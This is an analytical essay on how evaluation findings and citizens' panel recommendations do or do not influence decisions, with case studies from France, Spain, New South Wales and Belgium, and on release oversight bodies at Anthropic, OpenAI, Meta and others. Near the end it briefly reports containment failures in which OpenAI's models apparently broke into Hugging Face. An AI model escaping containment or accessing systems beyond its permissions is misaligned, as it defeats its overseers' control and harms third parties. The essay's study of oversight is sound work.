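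Longer reports would solve only part of the problem. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, some of whom said that policymakers often skim evaluations because they lack the time and technical background to read them closely. For now, the main readers are other evaluators. A report therefore needs a short version for people who can act on it and a full version for those who can advise them on whether to believe it. The short version should keep the two or three qualifications that would change a decision.

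### How the losses multiply

A finding that has to pass several steps can easily fail to get through even if each step works fairly well. An example with invented numbers shows why. It covers the five steps from recording a finding to acting on it, and counts only findings that deserve action. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers real evidence on the later steps, looking at how companies responded to evaluations. In the example, each percentage is the share of findings reaching a step that get past it, so multiplying the percentages gives the share that get through all five.

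| Invented case | Calculation | Findings that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 80% | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| The same, plus a second, fully independent route | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)² | 55% |
| Four steps at 90%, one at 20% | 0.9⁴ × 0.2 | 13% |
| The four good steps made perfect | 1⁴ × 0.2 | 20% |
| The weak step raised to 60% instead | 0.9⁴ × 0.6 | 39% |

If findings must pass through five steps and each step lets 80% through, about two-thirds are lost. When one step is much worse than the others, improving that step helps most. For example, if one step lets 20% through and the other four each let 90% through, raising the weak step to 60% triples the number of findings that get through, while perfecting the other four raises it by only about half. If a developer can block publication whenever it dislikes a result, better test methods will do little for the public until that changes.

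Neblo and White, like Mansbridge and colleagues, recommend redundancy. In the first invented case, one route fails 67% of the time. If a second route fails equally often and independently of the first, both fail 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so 55% of findings get through by at least one route.

In practice, the routes often fail for the same reason. Two evaluators may depend on one developer for access and lose it at the same time. A journalist and a regulator may rely on the same redacted report. In the case with one weak step, a fully independent second route would raise delivery from 13% to 25%. If both routes share the weak step, for instance because the same reluctant executive makes the final decision, delivery rises only to 18%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 20%. Australian critics of the food industry had an inquiry, a taskforce and a summit, but all three produced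 cautious recommendations for the same government to interpret.

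## Why do public panels, including those on AI, so often have no hold on decisions?

Mini-publics usually do well at recording and publishing their recommendations and the reasons for them. The process usually fails later, when somebody with power has to respond and act. National citizens' assemblies on climate change appear to have had limited influence on policy, according to CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre. One possible reason is that governments struggle to fit an assembly's recommendations into their policymaking.

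Public panels often have no hold on decisions partly because officials shape them before the members first meet. CAST notes that policymakers often choose an assembly's format and focus, and that both affect the outcome. The political scientist Maija Setälä complains in *Connecting deliberative mini-publics to representative decision making* that officials also tend to convene panels ad hoc. Even in Ireland, where assemblies have helped to change the constitution, the prime minister appoints the people who run them. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) adds that an Irish government can decline to hold an assembly, as the current one has, and that nobody else can start one.

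Whoever commissions a panel can keep awkward questions off its agenda, and the panel's advice binds nobody. When a panel makes dozens of proposals, officials can also adopt the ones they already liked and point to them as proof that they listened, which political scientists call cherry-picking. This form of decoupling is hard to spot because some of the panel's proposals do go ahead.

### Which proposals survive

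The best evidence on cherry-picking comes from *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), which traced what local authorities in Spain did with proposals from the public. The researchers randomly drew up to 20 proposals from each of 39 participatory exercises that municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had run between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 they used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to determine what had happened to each proposal. They dropped the cases in which important informants contradicted one another, which left 571 proposals. Some of the exercises were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money. Others were planning exercises, workshops or standing advisory councils, so the sample was not specific to mini-publics.

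Authorities fully implemented 35% of the proposals. About half of the rest were changed or only partly carried out, and the other half were rejected or never acted on. The researchers counted a proposal as a failure if a council formally accepted it but then did nothing. These councils were therefore more responsive than a cynic would expect.

But they listened selectively. Font and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influence of the town, the exercise and the proposal. The proposal mattered most, the design of the exercise mattered somewhat, and the town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no detectable difference. The table gives the model's estimates of the chance that an authority would implement a proposal in full.

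| Feature of the proposal | Chance if it has the feature | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The governing politicians and the responsible officials both fully support it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Authorities were also about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no resident had asked for them.

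That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the researchers relied heavily on interviews, some held seven years after the event, and an official may remember having supported whatever the council ended up building. A council can also reasonably reject something it can't afford, as long as it says so. But the pattern is strong, and the study probably makes the authorities look better than they were, since the worst-run exercises left no records to sample. A company could do the same thing with public advice on AI. If a panel made 20 suggestions, the company could adopt the seven it had already planned and truthfully report that it had acted on about a third of them.

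The better results for participatory budgets suggest a remedy, since the council has usually set the money aside before anyone makes a proposal, and residents often get to monitor the spending afterwards. Exercises with facilitators, good information and outside consultants also did well (a 45% chance of full implementation), although a council that pays for this support may already have been more willing to listen.

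### What happened to France's 149 climate proposals

To prevent cherry-picking, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate "unfiltered" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. After the yellow-vest protests, the government had asked 150 people, chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, according to Courant's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021). The consultancy Carbone 4 reports that Macron kept three "wild cards" for refusing proposals. The convention produced 149 proposals and he committed himself to 146, according to IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*.

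The climate bill that went to parliament contained fewer than half of the convention's proposals, and the German broadcaster DW found members deflated before the debate had begun. Counting only the bill is a bit unfair, since the government could carry out some measures by other means. Later tallies tried to cover all the proposals.

| Who counted | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or in altered form | Not adopted |
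|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone 4 | 18 of 149 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The second row comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which argues that the convention had more effect than people generally assume. The paper found that some of the convention's proposals were new to the political debate, so the government was not only choosing ideas it already had. But the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones.

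The two tallies differ on how many proposals disappeared, but in both, proposals most often survived in altered form. That category can cover very different outcomes. In the Spanish study, it included an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got at weekends, and programmes that a council set up and then abandoned. Anyone who reports that a government "took up" 71% of a panel's proposals should have to say what the changes were.

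Courant sees the convention as a warning against states making promises they can't keep. A president cannot oblige parliament to pass a text unamended, so delivering on "unfiltered" was never entirely within Macron's power. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens' assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Graham Smith, who worked on both the Spanish and the French studies, partly blames short political memories and a lack of follow-up. When nobody is assigned to check on a promise, it gets forgotten once the ministers who made it have moved on.

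### Advising, collaborating and scrutinising

Panels can relate to politicians in different ways, each with its own weakness. *Advisory, Collaborative and Scrutinizing Roles of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Setälä, 2021) distinguishes three roles.

Most mini-publics are advisory. Denmark held 22 "consensus conferences" between 1987 and 2002, at which 14 citizens studied a technology such as genetic engineering in agriculture or electronic surveillance and wrote a statement for parliament. An independent public board, not ministers, chose the topics. In a survey, a clear majority of members of parliament claimed to have read at least some of the reports, and a few reports led to parliamentary initiatives. But each member could use or ignore a statement, which makes this advisory role especially vulnerable to cherry-picking. Setälä suspects that Danish politicians were open-minded partly because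 their parties seldom had a position on these subjects. An AI company usually has a position on whatever it asks a panel to discuss, or at least a commercial interest in it.

In a collaborative mini-public, decision-makers sit among the citizens. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens and 33 politicians, and its work led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage. Supporters of this design hope that politicians who take part will defend the results afterwards. But the politicians may dominate the discussion, because they know more and are practised at debate. Some evidence suggests they did not dominate in Ireland, but a British experiment with mixed membership went less well. Even in Ireland, the politicians seem to have been reluctant to promote changes to the electoral system that had elected them. A mixed panel also finds it hard to criticise the decision afterwards,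 since the decision-makers were members of the panel. If engineers from an AI company joined a citizens' panel, their advantage in knowledge would probably be greater than any politician's.

A scrutinising mini-public examines a proposal or decision and makes those responsible justify it. One of the few examples so far is the American Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel studies a measure before a public vote and sends all voters a short statement of the facts and arguments. Setälä finds this role the most promising, because the panel stays at a distance from decision-makers and politicians who expect questions have a reason to work out their answers earlier. But the panel needs clear rules about what it may examine and who must reply, and politicians have little incentive to write such rules for a body that will criticise them.

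### Two juries inside a parliamentary inquiry

An advisory panel can work much more closely with decision-makers than most do. In late 2011 the energy minister of New South Wales asked the state parliament's Public Accounts Committee to examine the economics of generating electricity. The committee had six members, four of them from the governing coalition. It gathered evidence in the usual ways, holding two public hearings, visiting three power plants and collecting 39 written submissions. But its chair, Jonathan O'Dea, also wanted to hear from people who would never write a submission, so he turned to the newDemocracy Foundation, which organises citizens' juries.

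The foundation drew two juries, one in Sydney and one in the rural centre of Tamworth, from the responses to 8,000 invitations sent to random addresses. In total, 54 people took part, and each jury met four or five times over ten weeks in mid-2012. The jurors had a narrower task than the committee did. They were asked to rank alternative forms of energy generation, identify the barriers to them and recommend what to do.

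For *Elected Representatives and Democratic Innovation*, Hendriks (2013) interviewed six members of parliament before and after the juries met and watched four of them visit the Tamworth jury. newDemocracy paid for the research, so the study's praise for the process deserves some caution, but Hendriks is frank about what the committee left out.

The committee considered both jury reports at a meeting in September 2012. In November it published them in full as appendices to its own report, with a summary in one chapter. Of its 24 recommendations, one asked the government to consider holding more exercises of this kind, and another passed on a proposal that it credited to the Sydney jury. Several more dealt with consumers' concerns, such as managing demand for electricity. The committee also agreed with the Sydney jury, and not with Tamworth's, that the minister should raise nuclear power with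 the other Australian governments, but it was less receptive to the juries' bolder ideas.

| What the jurors wanted | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| Federal clean energy money to extend the grid to renewable sources (Sydney) | Asked the minister to put the jury's proposal to the federal government |
| Targets well beyond the national goal of 20% renewable energy by 2020 (Tamworth) | Noted them and rejected them as interference in the market |
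| Action on the subsidies that favour coal-fired power (Tamworth) | Said the state should sell or lease one coal mine, and left the wider advantage alone |
| No coal seam gas (Tamworth), or stricter controls on it (Sydney) | Recommended a public education campaign |
| Continued state ownership of the poles and wires (Tamworth) | Made no recommendation |

The Tamworth jurors had spent weeks studying energy and still did not trust coal seam gas technology. The committee treated their distrust as a lack of information. An AI company could easily do the same by answering people who object to a feature with a clearer explanation of how it works.

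One member of the committee told Hendriks that the jurors' ideas were often included in the recommendations "when there's no complicating factors". These were mainly government policy and party positions. Members said they had discussed all the jurors' recommendations at length, but they did so in private, and Boswell and colleagues point out that researchers have only the members' account of these discussions.

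Even so, the juries had more influence than most mini-publics, and Hendriks offers a rough explanation. O'Dea championed them from the start, encouraged his colleagues to visit and helped to write the final report. An outside organiser made the process look independent, and the committee was used to working across party lines. Most importantly, the politicians met the jurors. They had expected something like a focus group but were impressed by how much the jurors knew, and several felt they owed them a proper answer. One said he would not normally feel that way about public submissions. The effect had limits, however. Another member praised the juries for reminding everyone to keep prices low, which neither jury had made a priority.

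Hendriks (2015), in *Coupling citizens and elites in deliberative systems*, uses the case to develop the idea of "designed coupling", meaning institutional mechanisms that link otherwise unconnected forums. In New South Wales, the design gave the juries a place in the inquiry's timetable and a committee to receive their reports, both of which a jury lacks if it only publishes a report. She stresses that this formal link was not enough without people willing to work in an unfamiliar setting and leaders who could persuade them to try.

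Another problem was that the committee itself could only advise. When the government replied in June 2013, it answered the recommendation to hold more deliberative exercises by pointing to its support for a consumer advocacy body and to a website listing public consultations. On money for the grid, it deferred to a review already under way. The design thus gave the jurors a strong link to the committee but almost none to the ministers who would have to act. A panel on AI could have the same problem if it reported to a company's policy team and the executives who approve releases never had to reply.

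Nine years later O'Dea, by then Speaker of the state's lower house, was still recommending the method to other committees in a letter in newDemocracy's *New Options For Parliamentary Committees* (2021). This suggests that the method had not become routine.

### A permanent council in German-speaking Belgium

The New South Wales juries depended on one enthusiastic chair. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community (Ostbelgien) tried to avoid that kind of dependence with a law it passed unanimously in 2019. *Deliberative Policy (Sub)System* (Anđelković and Tepavac, 2026) describes how it works. A permanent council has 24 citizens, chosen by lot, who serve for 18 months, and a third of them are replaced every six months. The council decides what to discuss and can set up as many as three citizens' panels in a term. Each panel has 25 to 50 members, also chosen by lot, who meet at least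 three times over three months. Any group of 100 citizens can suggest a topic, and so can the government or a parliamentary group. Full-time officials run the lotteries and organise the meetings.

The council continues after each panel has finished and tracks what parliament does with the recommendations, so it scrutinises as well as advises. Although the advice is still not binding, this deals with two of the faults that weaken ordinary panels: politicians no longer control the agenda, and somebody has the job of noticing when they fail to act.

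Anđelković and Tepavac credit the model with a strong impact on policy, but they give no figures to compare with the Spanish or French ones. They also think it depends on support from all parties. Saintraint, who used to work on citizens' committees at another Belgian parliament, is more guarded and writes that permanent bodies in Belgium still rely heavily on political will. The law can guarantee that the council meets and asks questions, a guarantee that an Irish assembly or an AI company's panel doesn't have.

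### Should a panel bind people who were not on it?

Panels' advice is easy to ignore, but the political theorist Cristina Lafont gives the best-known argument against making it binding in *Democracy Without Shortcuts*. Suppose a panel votes 60 to 40 for a policy after a month of study. Its defenders may say the vote shows what the whole public would think after the same study, but the 40 studied too and still disagreed. A citizen who was not there cannot tell which side she would have taken, so she has no reason to treat the majority's view as her own better-informed opinion. Making the result binding would require her to defer blindly to people she did not choose and cannot remove. Lafont sees this as a shortcut that avoids the hard work of changing the public's actual opinions.

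Setälä replies that there's little evidence of people deferring blindly to mini-publics, whose recommendations the wider public hardly notices. She also thinks Lafont expects a great deal of ordinary citizens, since nobody can form a considered view on every political issue and any large democracy has to divide up the work. These are decent replies to the worry that people will follow a panel's advice without thinking, but they do little to answer the objection to binding decisions. Setälä herself accepts that members chosen by lot lack the authorisation and accountability that elections provide.

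A different reply is to tie the panel to the public from the start. In Flanders, the Green Party introduced a bill under which 80,000 signatures would have triggered a citizens' assembly on a topic the signatories chose. Anyone could have joined an online discussion first, and the assembly would have sent its conclusions to parliament for debate. This would have met most of Lafont's concerns, since the public would have set the agenda and parliament would still have made the decision. Parliament voted the bill down, though most parties had said they liked the idea of some form of mini-public.

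Lafont's objection is also weaker when a company would otherwise make the decision. An AI developer that let a panel write some of its rules would be giving up its own discretion, and the public would lose no vote that it now has. It would still be unclear whom the panel represents. For example, a sample of Americans has no obvious claim to settle how a chatbot talks to people in Nigeria. Even if panels should not have binding powers, the objection is no reason against requiring a company to give them a reasoned answer, because everyone would still be free to disagree.

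### Public input at the AI companies

AI companies began to experiment with public input in 2023. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, thinks these efforts matter but have familiar faults. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she said that the labs set the agenda, the public's input is only advisory and its effect is unclear. She also criticised exercises that exclude people who don't already know about AI.

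Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI produced a small change that outsiders can trace. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles they would choose. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and voted online on one another's suggestions, but they did not discuss them, so the exercise was closer to an interactive survey than to a mini-public. The organisers edited the popular statements into a public constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

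The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and language. Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the public one, but in March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle from this work, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This counts as uptake, though of the kind of cheap, uncontroversial proposal that Font and colleagues would expect to survive.

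In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI suggested sample questions and said the results would not bind it. The teams worked with different groups of people and were mainly testing methods, so they did not produce a common set of recommendations for OpenAI to accept or refuse. In January 2024 the company announced that it would form its own team to build on their work.

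In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a later exercise with a clearer target: its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible model responses, and had checked their preferences against the document. The participants mostly agreed with it. Where they did not, OpenAI's staff drafted changes, adopted some and set others aside. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the Model Spec, so this exercise is easier to check than most corporate consultations. But the staff decided what each disagreement meant, and participants had no meeting at which they could correct the staff's interpretations.

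Meta has gone furthest in getting people to talk to one another. In October 2023, it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online community forum where about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations and chatbots that seem human, provided that users know about it. Meta was also a partner in the Stanford forum on AI agents, whose participants wanted users to approve an agent's final action. It's difficult to say what either forum changed. Even if Meta's products come to match the participants' wishes, the company might well have told users what a product does, or asked them to confirm a purchase, without the forums.

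### Panels that governments and civil society convened

Panels outside the companies can ask harder questions, but they are further from the people who build AI. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel on AI, with 11 members of the public who followed the events around the summit. Their requests included an international body to govern AI and a larger role for citizens. Because Connected by Data chose the subject itself, ministers could not narrow it, but they had not agreed to reply to the panel.

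Between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, a panel of 60 randomly selected people discussed what the EU should do about AI and gave the Belgian government nine messages. By then, negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act. The panel could hope to influence the EU's priorities for the following years, but it came too late for the most important European decision on AI. Participatory budgets avoid this mistake by asking people before the local council has spent the money.

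The Swiss citizens' assembly on AI made the most concrete demands, such as a levy on AI providers for lost jobs. Two parliamentarians spoke at the assembly, which gave its members a contact in parliament, as in New South Wales. But a university had set the subject, and no committee was expecting the report. The Spanish evidence suggests that the levy would have had poor prospects even with a committee expecting the report, because it is costly and challenges existing policy.

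### How much power did these panels have?

*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for comparing such exercises by how much of a decision a company or regulator has handed over to a democratic process. The paper illustrates the scale with rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

- Level 0: the company writes the rules alone.
- Level 1: the public advises, when the company wishes and on a question that it has chosen.
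- Level 2: the public's process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- Level 3: the rules are binding as long as they are feasible.
- Level 4: the company also commits itself in advance to holding a binding process at set times, such as every year or before it releases a newly trained model.
- Level 5: the public also controls when and how such processes happen, within a system of checks and balances.

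Two of the eight authors worked at Meta, but they do not treat the company especially favorably. They rated Anthropic's exercise and two of Meta's arrangements. The other ratings below are inferences from their definitions.

| Exercise | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | Between 0 and 1 | Ovadya and colleagues saw a move from 0 to 1, with a few features closer to 2 |
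| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants | Between 0 and 1 | The teams tested methods, and OpenAI ruled out binding results |
| OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec | 1 | OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make |
| Meta's community forums | 1 | The results inform Meta, though the 2023 forum rated above 1 for how well it represented people |
| Belgian government panel of 2024 | 1 | The government asked for advice and was free to ignore it |
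| People's Panel on AI and the Swiss assembly | 0 | No authority had agreed to use the results |

None of them reached Level 2. France promised "unfiltered" proposals, with three vetoes the president had reserved in advance. That looked a lot like Level 2, but what followed was closer to Level 1. A rating should therefore depend on what the authority does as well as what it announces.

The council in German-speaking Belgium doesn't fit the scale well. It sets its own agenda and starts its own panels, which are powers from the top of the scale, but it rates only Level 1 because its recommendations don't bind parliament. A company could copy that arrangement without giving up any decisions, by letting a standing group of users choose the questions and publish a yearly account of what the company had done about the answers. It would get little credit for this on the scale. The scale also doesn't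 measure results, so an exercise that changed one line of a constitution can rate the same as one that changed nothing, and Ovadya and colleagues leave open when a higher level would be worth the cost and risk.

Meta already accepts binding outside decisions on one narrow matter. Its Oversight Board, made up of appointed experts rather than a sample of the public, can overrule the company on whether an individual post stays up. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta can keep the rule under which it removed a post even when it has to restore that post. Ovadya and colleagues rate the power Meta has handed over at Level 4 for the rulings on posts and Level 1 for the broader policy recommendations.

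## How do findings leave a company's own review bodies?

Unlike a citizens' panel, a company's own reviewers see AI models before release, and some can block the release. Their findings may need to reach both the people who approve releases and people outside the company who can check those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both have fairly detailed processes for reporting findings internally, but their processes for reporting them externally are more limited.

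### Who can stop a release at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's main internal finding is its risk report, which sets out how dangerous the company thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the company publishes one every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they send the report and their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that elects most of the directors. They must also pass on the colleagues' criticisms, so directors can see what the staff objected to.

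The board and the trust have a bigger role when Anthropic concludes that AI in general has become very risky but that its own models add relatively little to the danger from everyone else's. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the report. The extra check is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure that the approvals come first, and how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

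The trust's power over releases is otherwise indirect. It has seats for five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' special shares let them choose the other three. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes a limit on the trust's power. A board committee can refuse the trust's choice of one "designated" director, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of employees.

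Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and its membership supports this second view. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), two of them partners at the law firm that advised on the design, described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. But in October 2026 the four trustees were a global health expert, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist.

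The trust can require Anthropic to arrange an external review of a risk report, and the trust must approve the reviewers. This lesser-known power may be more useful for getting findings out, although the review can be private. If the trustees never used their powers, other shareholders could do little about it. Sharma notes that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

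At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can overrule that decision. The committee's powers now rest on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which accompanied the company's restructuring. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's policy contains no equally clear power to block a release.

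The committee has used its power, but the public learned this only through a lawsuit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He later had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed models at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. The findings reached someone who acted on them, but outsiders still don't know what was wrong with the models.

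| Body | Who receives its findings | Can it stop a release? | What leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, the trust and staff | Yes | A risk report, with redactions marked |
| Anthropic's board | Management and the trust | The policy requires its approval only when the comparison with rivals is important | Changes to the policy, which the board approves |
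| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board and management, which it advises | Same as the board; it can also replace directors | An external review, if it asks for a public one |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Management | No, it recommends | Whatever OpenAI publishes about a model |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The company, which must comply | Yes | Little, because its proceedings are confidential |

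A committee can act only on the information it receives. The campaign Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told OpenAI's committee about earlier containment failures before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. It also found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. The committee may still have some, and OpenAI could easily say whether it does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists outside evaluators who now work inside the company, and they could become another source of information for the committee.

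Other developers have generally written down less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores cover only what companies had put in writing, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. Still, an employee with an alarming test result needs to know who can act on it, and could not find that out from many of these documents.

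### Appointing, dissolving, binding and publishing

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) was an early attempt to list the choices a company faces when it sets up an ethics board, a group meant to promote the company's ethical behaviour. Most of these choices also apply to safety committees.

**Who appoints the members?** Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors, though the company's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At OpenAI, the difficulty is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they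 oversee. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Managers can disband an internal group whenever they like. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI would find it harder to abolish its Safety and Security Committee because it has made commitments about the committee to a state attorney general.

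A company can also leave its reviewers in place but change the rules they apply. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a log of the changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework in August 2026, after the break-in. The existing version, from April 2025, did not mention the committee's new power to halt a release.

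In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make decisions binding on its company, Meta's Oversight Board. They expected most companies to resist giving up that much power. They also pointed out that a company can still ignore a contractually binding decision, and that the worst legal result is liability for breach of contract.

Formal power can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test a safety finding. It suggests, though, that directors need allies before they use a drastic power. Stopping a launch also takes money, so Sharma recommends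 that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, to find out whether the company could afford one.

An advisory board can at least embarrass the company if it is allowed to publish its findings. Anthropic's risk reports fall between full publication and secrecy. The company may redact trade secrets, dangerous details and private information, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. If a heavily redacted report covers models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, an outside reviewer must comment on it. Anthropic asks for these comments within 30 days but sets itself no deadline for answering them.

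### What was missing at Google and Axon

In 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Employees petitioned against two of the appointments, and one member resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up. Google closed the council a week after the announcement, before it had any findings to pass on. Google had chosen the members without a process that its staff accepted, so the council lacked a connection to the people whose trust it needed. Schuett and colleagues suggest a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise to make the first appointments.

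Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that lasted much longer and published two annual reports. In 2022 a majority of its members advised against a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to put such drones in schools, without consulting the board about the new plan. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon had received the board's advice, but it had no duty to respond or to consult the board again when the plan changed. The resignations did have an effect, since Axon then paused the project, but the members could use that form of pressure only once.

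### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has built the most complete set of links between a company and a review body it funds. The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, began accepting cases in October 2020. Meta funds a trust, which funds the company that employs the board's members on contract. Meta appointed the trustees, but it pays several years in advance, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. When Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023, the board had 22 part-time members and a budget of $20 million a year. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, and a committee of the board proposes new ones.

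A case starts with an appeal from a user or a referral from Meta. A panel of the board rules on it, and Meta has seven days to comply unless that would break the law. Meta may reject the board's policy recommendations, but it must say publicly within 60 days what it will do and why.

In June 2023 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video. In August it refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months, saying this would depart from its normal enforcement rules. The recommendation and the refusal were both public, so anyone could judge Meta's reason.

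In February 2024 the board considered a case that concerned AI more directly, involving a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. It agreed that Meta's rules allowed the video, because they covered only AI-made footage of people saying things they had never said. But it called those rules incoherent and recommended labelling manipulated media more widely instead of removing it. In April Meta announced that it would label many more AI-generated images, videos and recordings, and would stop removing posts solely for breaking the old rule. The change matched the recommendation, though Meta may have been considering it already.

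Meta and the board both track what happens to the board's recommendations. The board separates changes that published information can confirm from those that Meta only reports having made, and it also counts recommendations that Meta declined, left out or reframed. The Australian government's treatment of the obesity recommendations would have fallen into that last category. By the board's count in 2025, Meta had carried out or was making progress on about three-quarters of the more than 300 recommendations since 2021. The share it had finished was lower, and the count weights trivial and major changes equally.

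The board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and decides a few dozen at most, so critics say it is too small to matter. Its defenders answer that it picks cases with wider significance, and that Meta has promised to apply each ruling to identical posts in the same context where feasible. This defense is reasonable for clear-cut posts but weaker for those that depend on context.

The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021, after The Wall Street Journal exposed details of "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users extra protection from having their posts removed, the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about it. Meta then asked the board to review the programme and agreed to adopt most of its 32 recommendations at least in part. The duty to respond worked well once the board knew what to ask about, but the board learned that only because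 of a leak.

Meta can also change its rules without waiting for the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board said in April that Meta had acted hastily and had not shown that it examined the effects on human rights beforehand.

An AI developer could copy most of this arrangement, but a 60-day deadline would often be too slow. The company could release a model and have millions of people using it before the reply was due. For a finding about an unreleased model, the company would have to reply before the launch.

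### When the board stays silent

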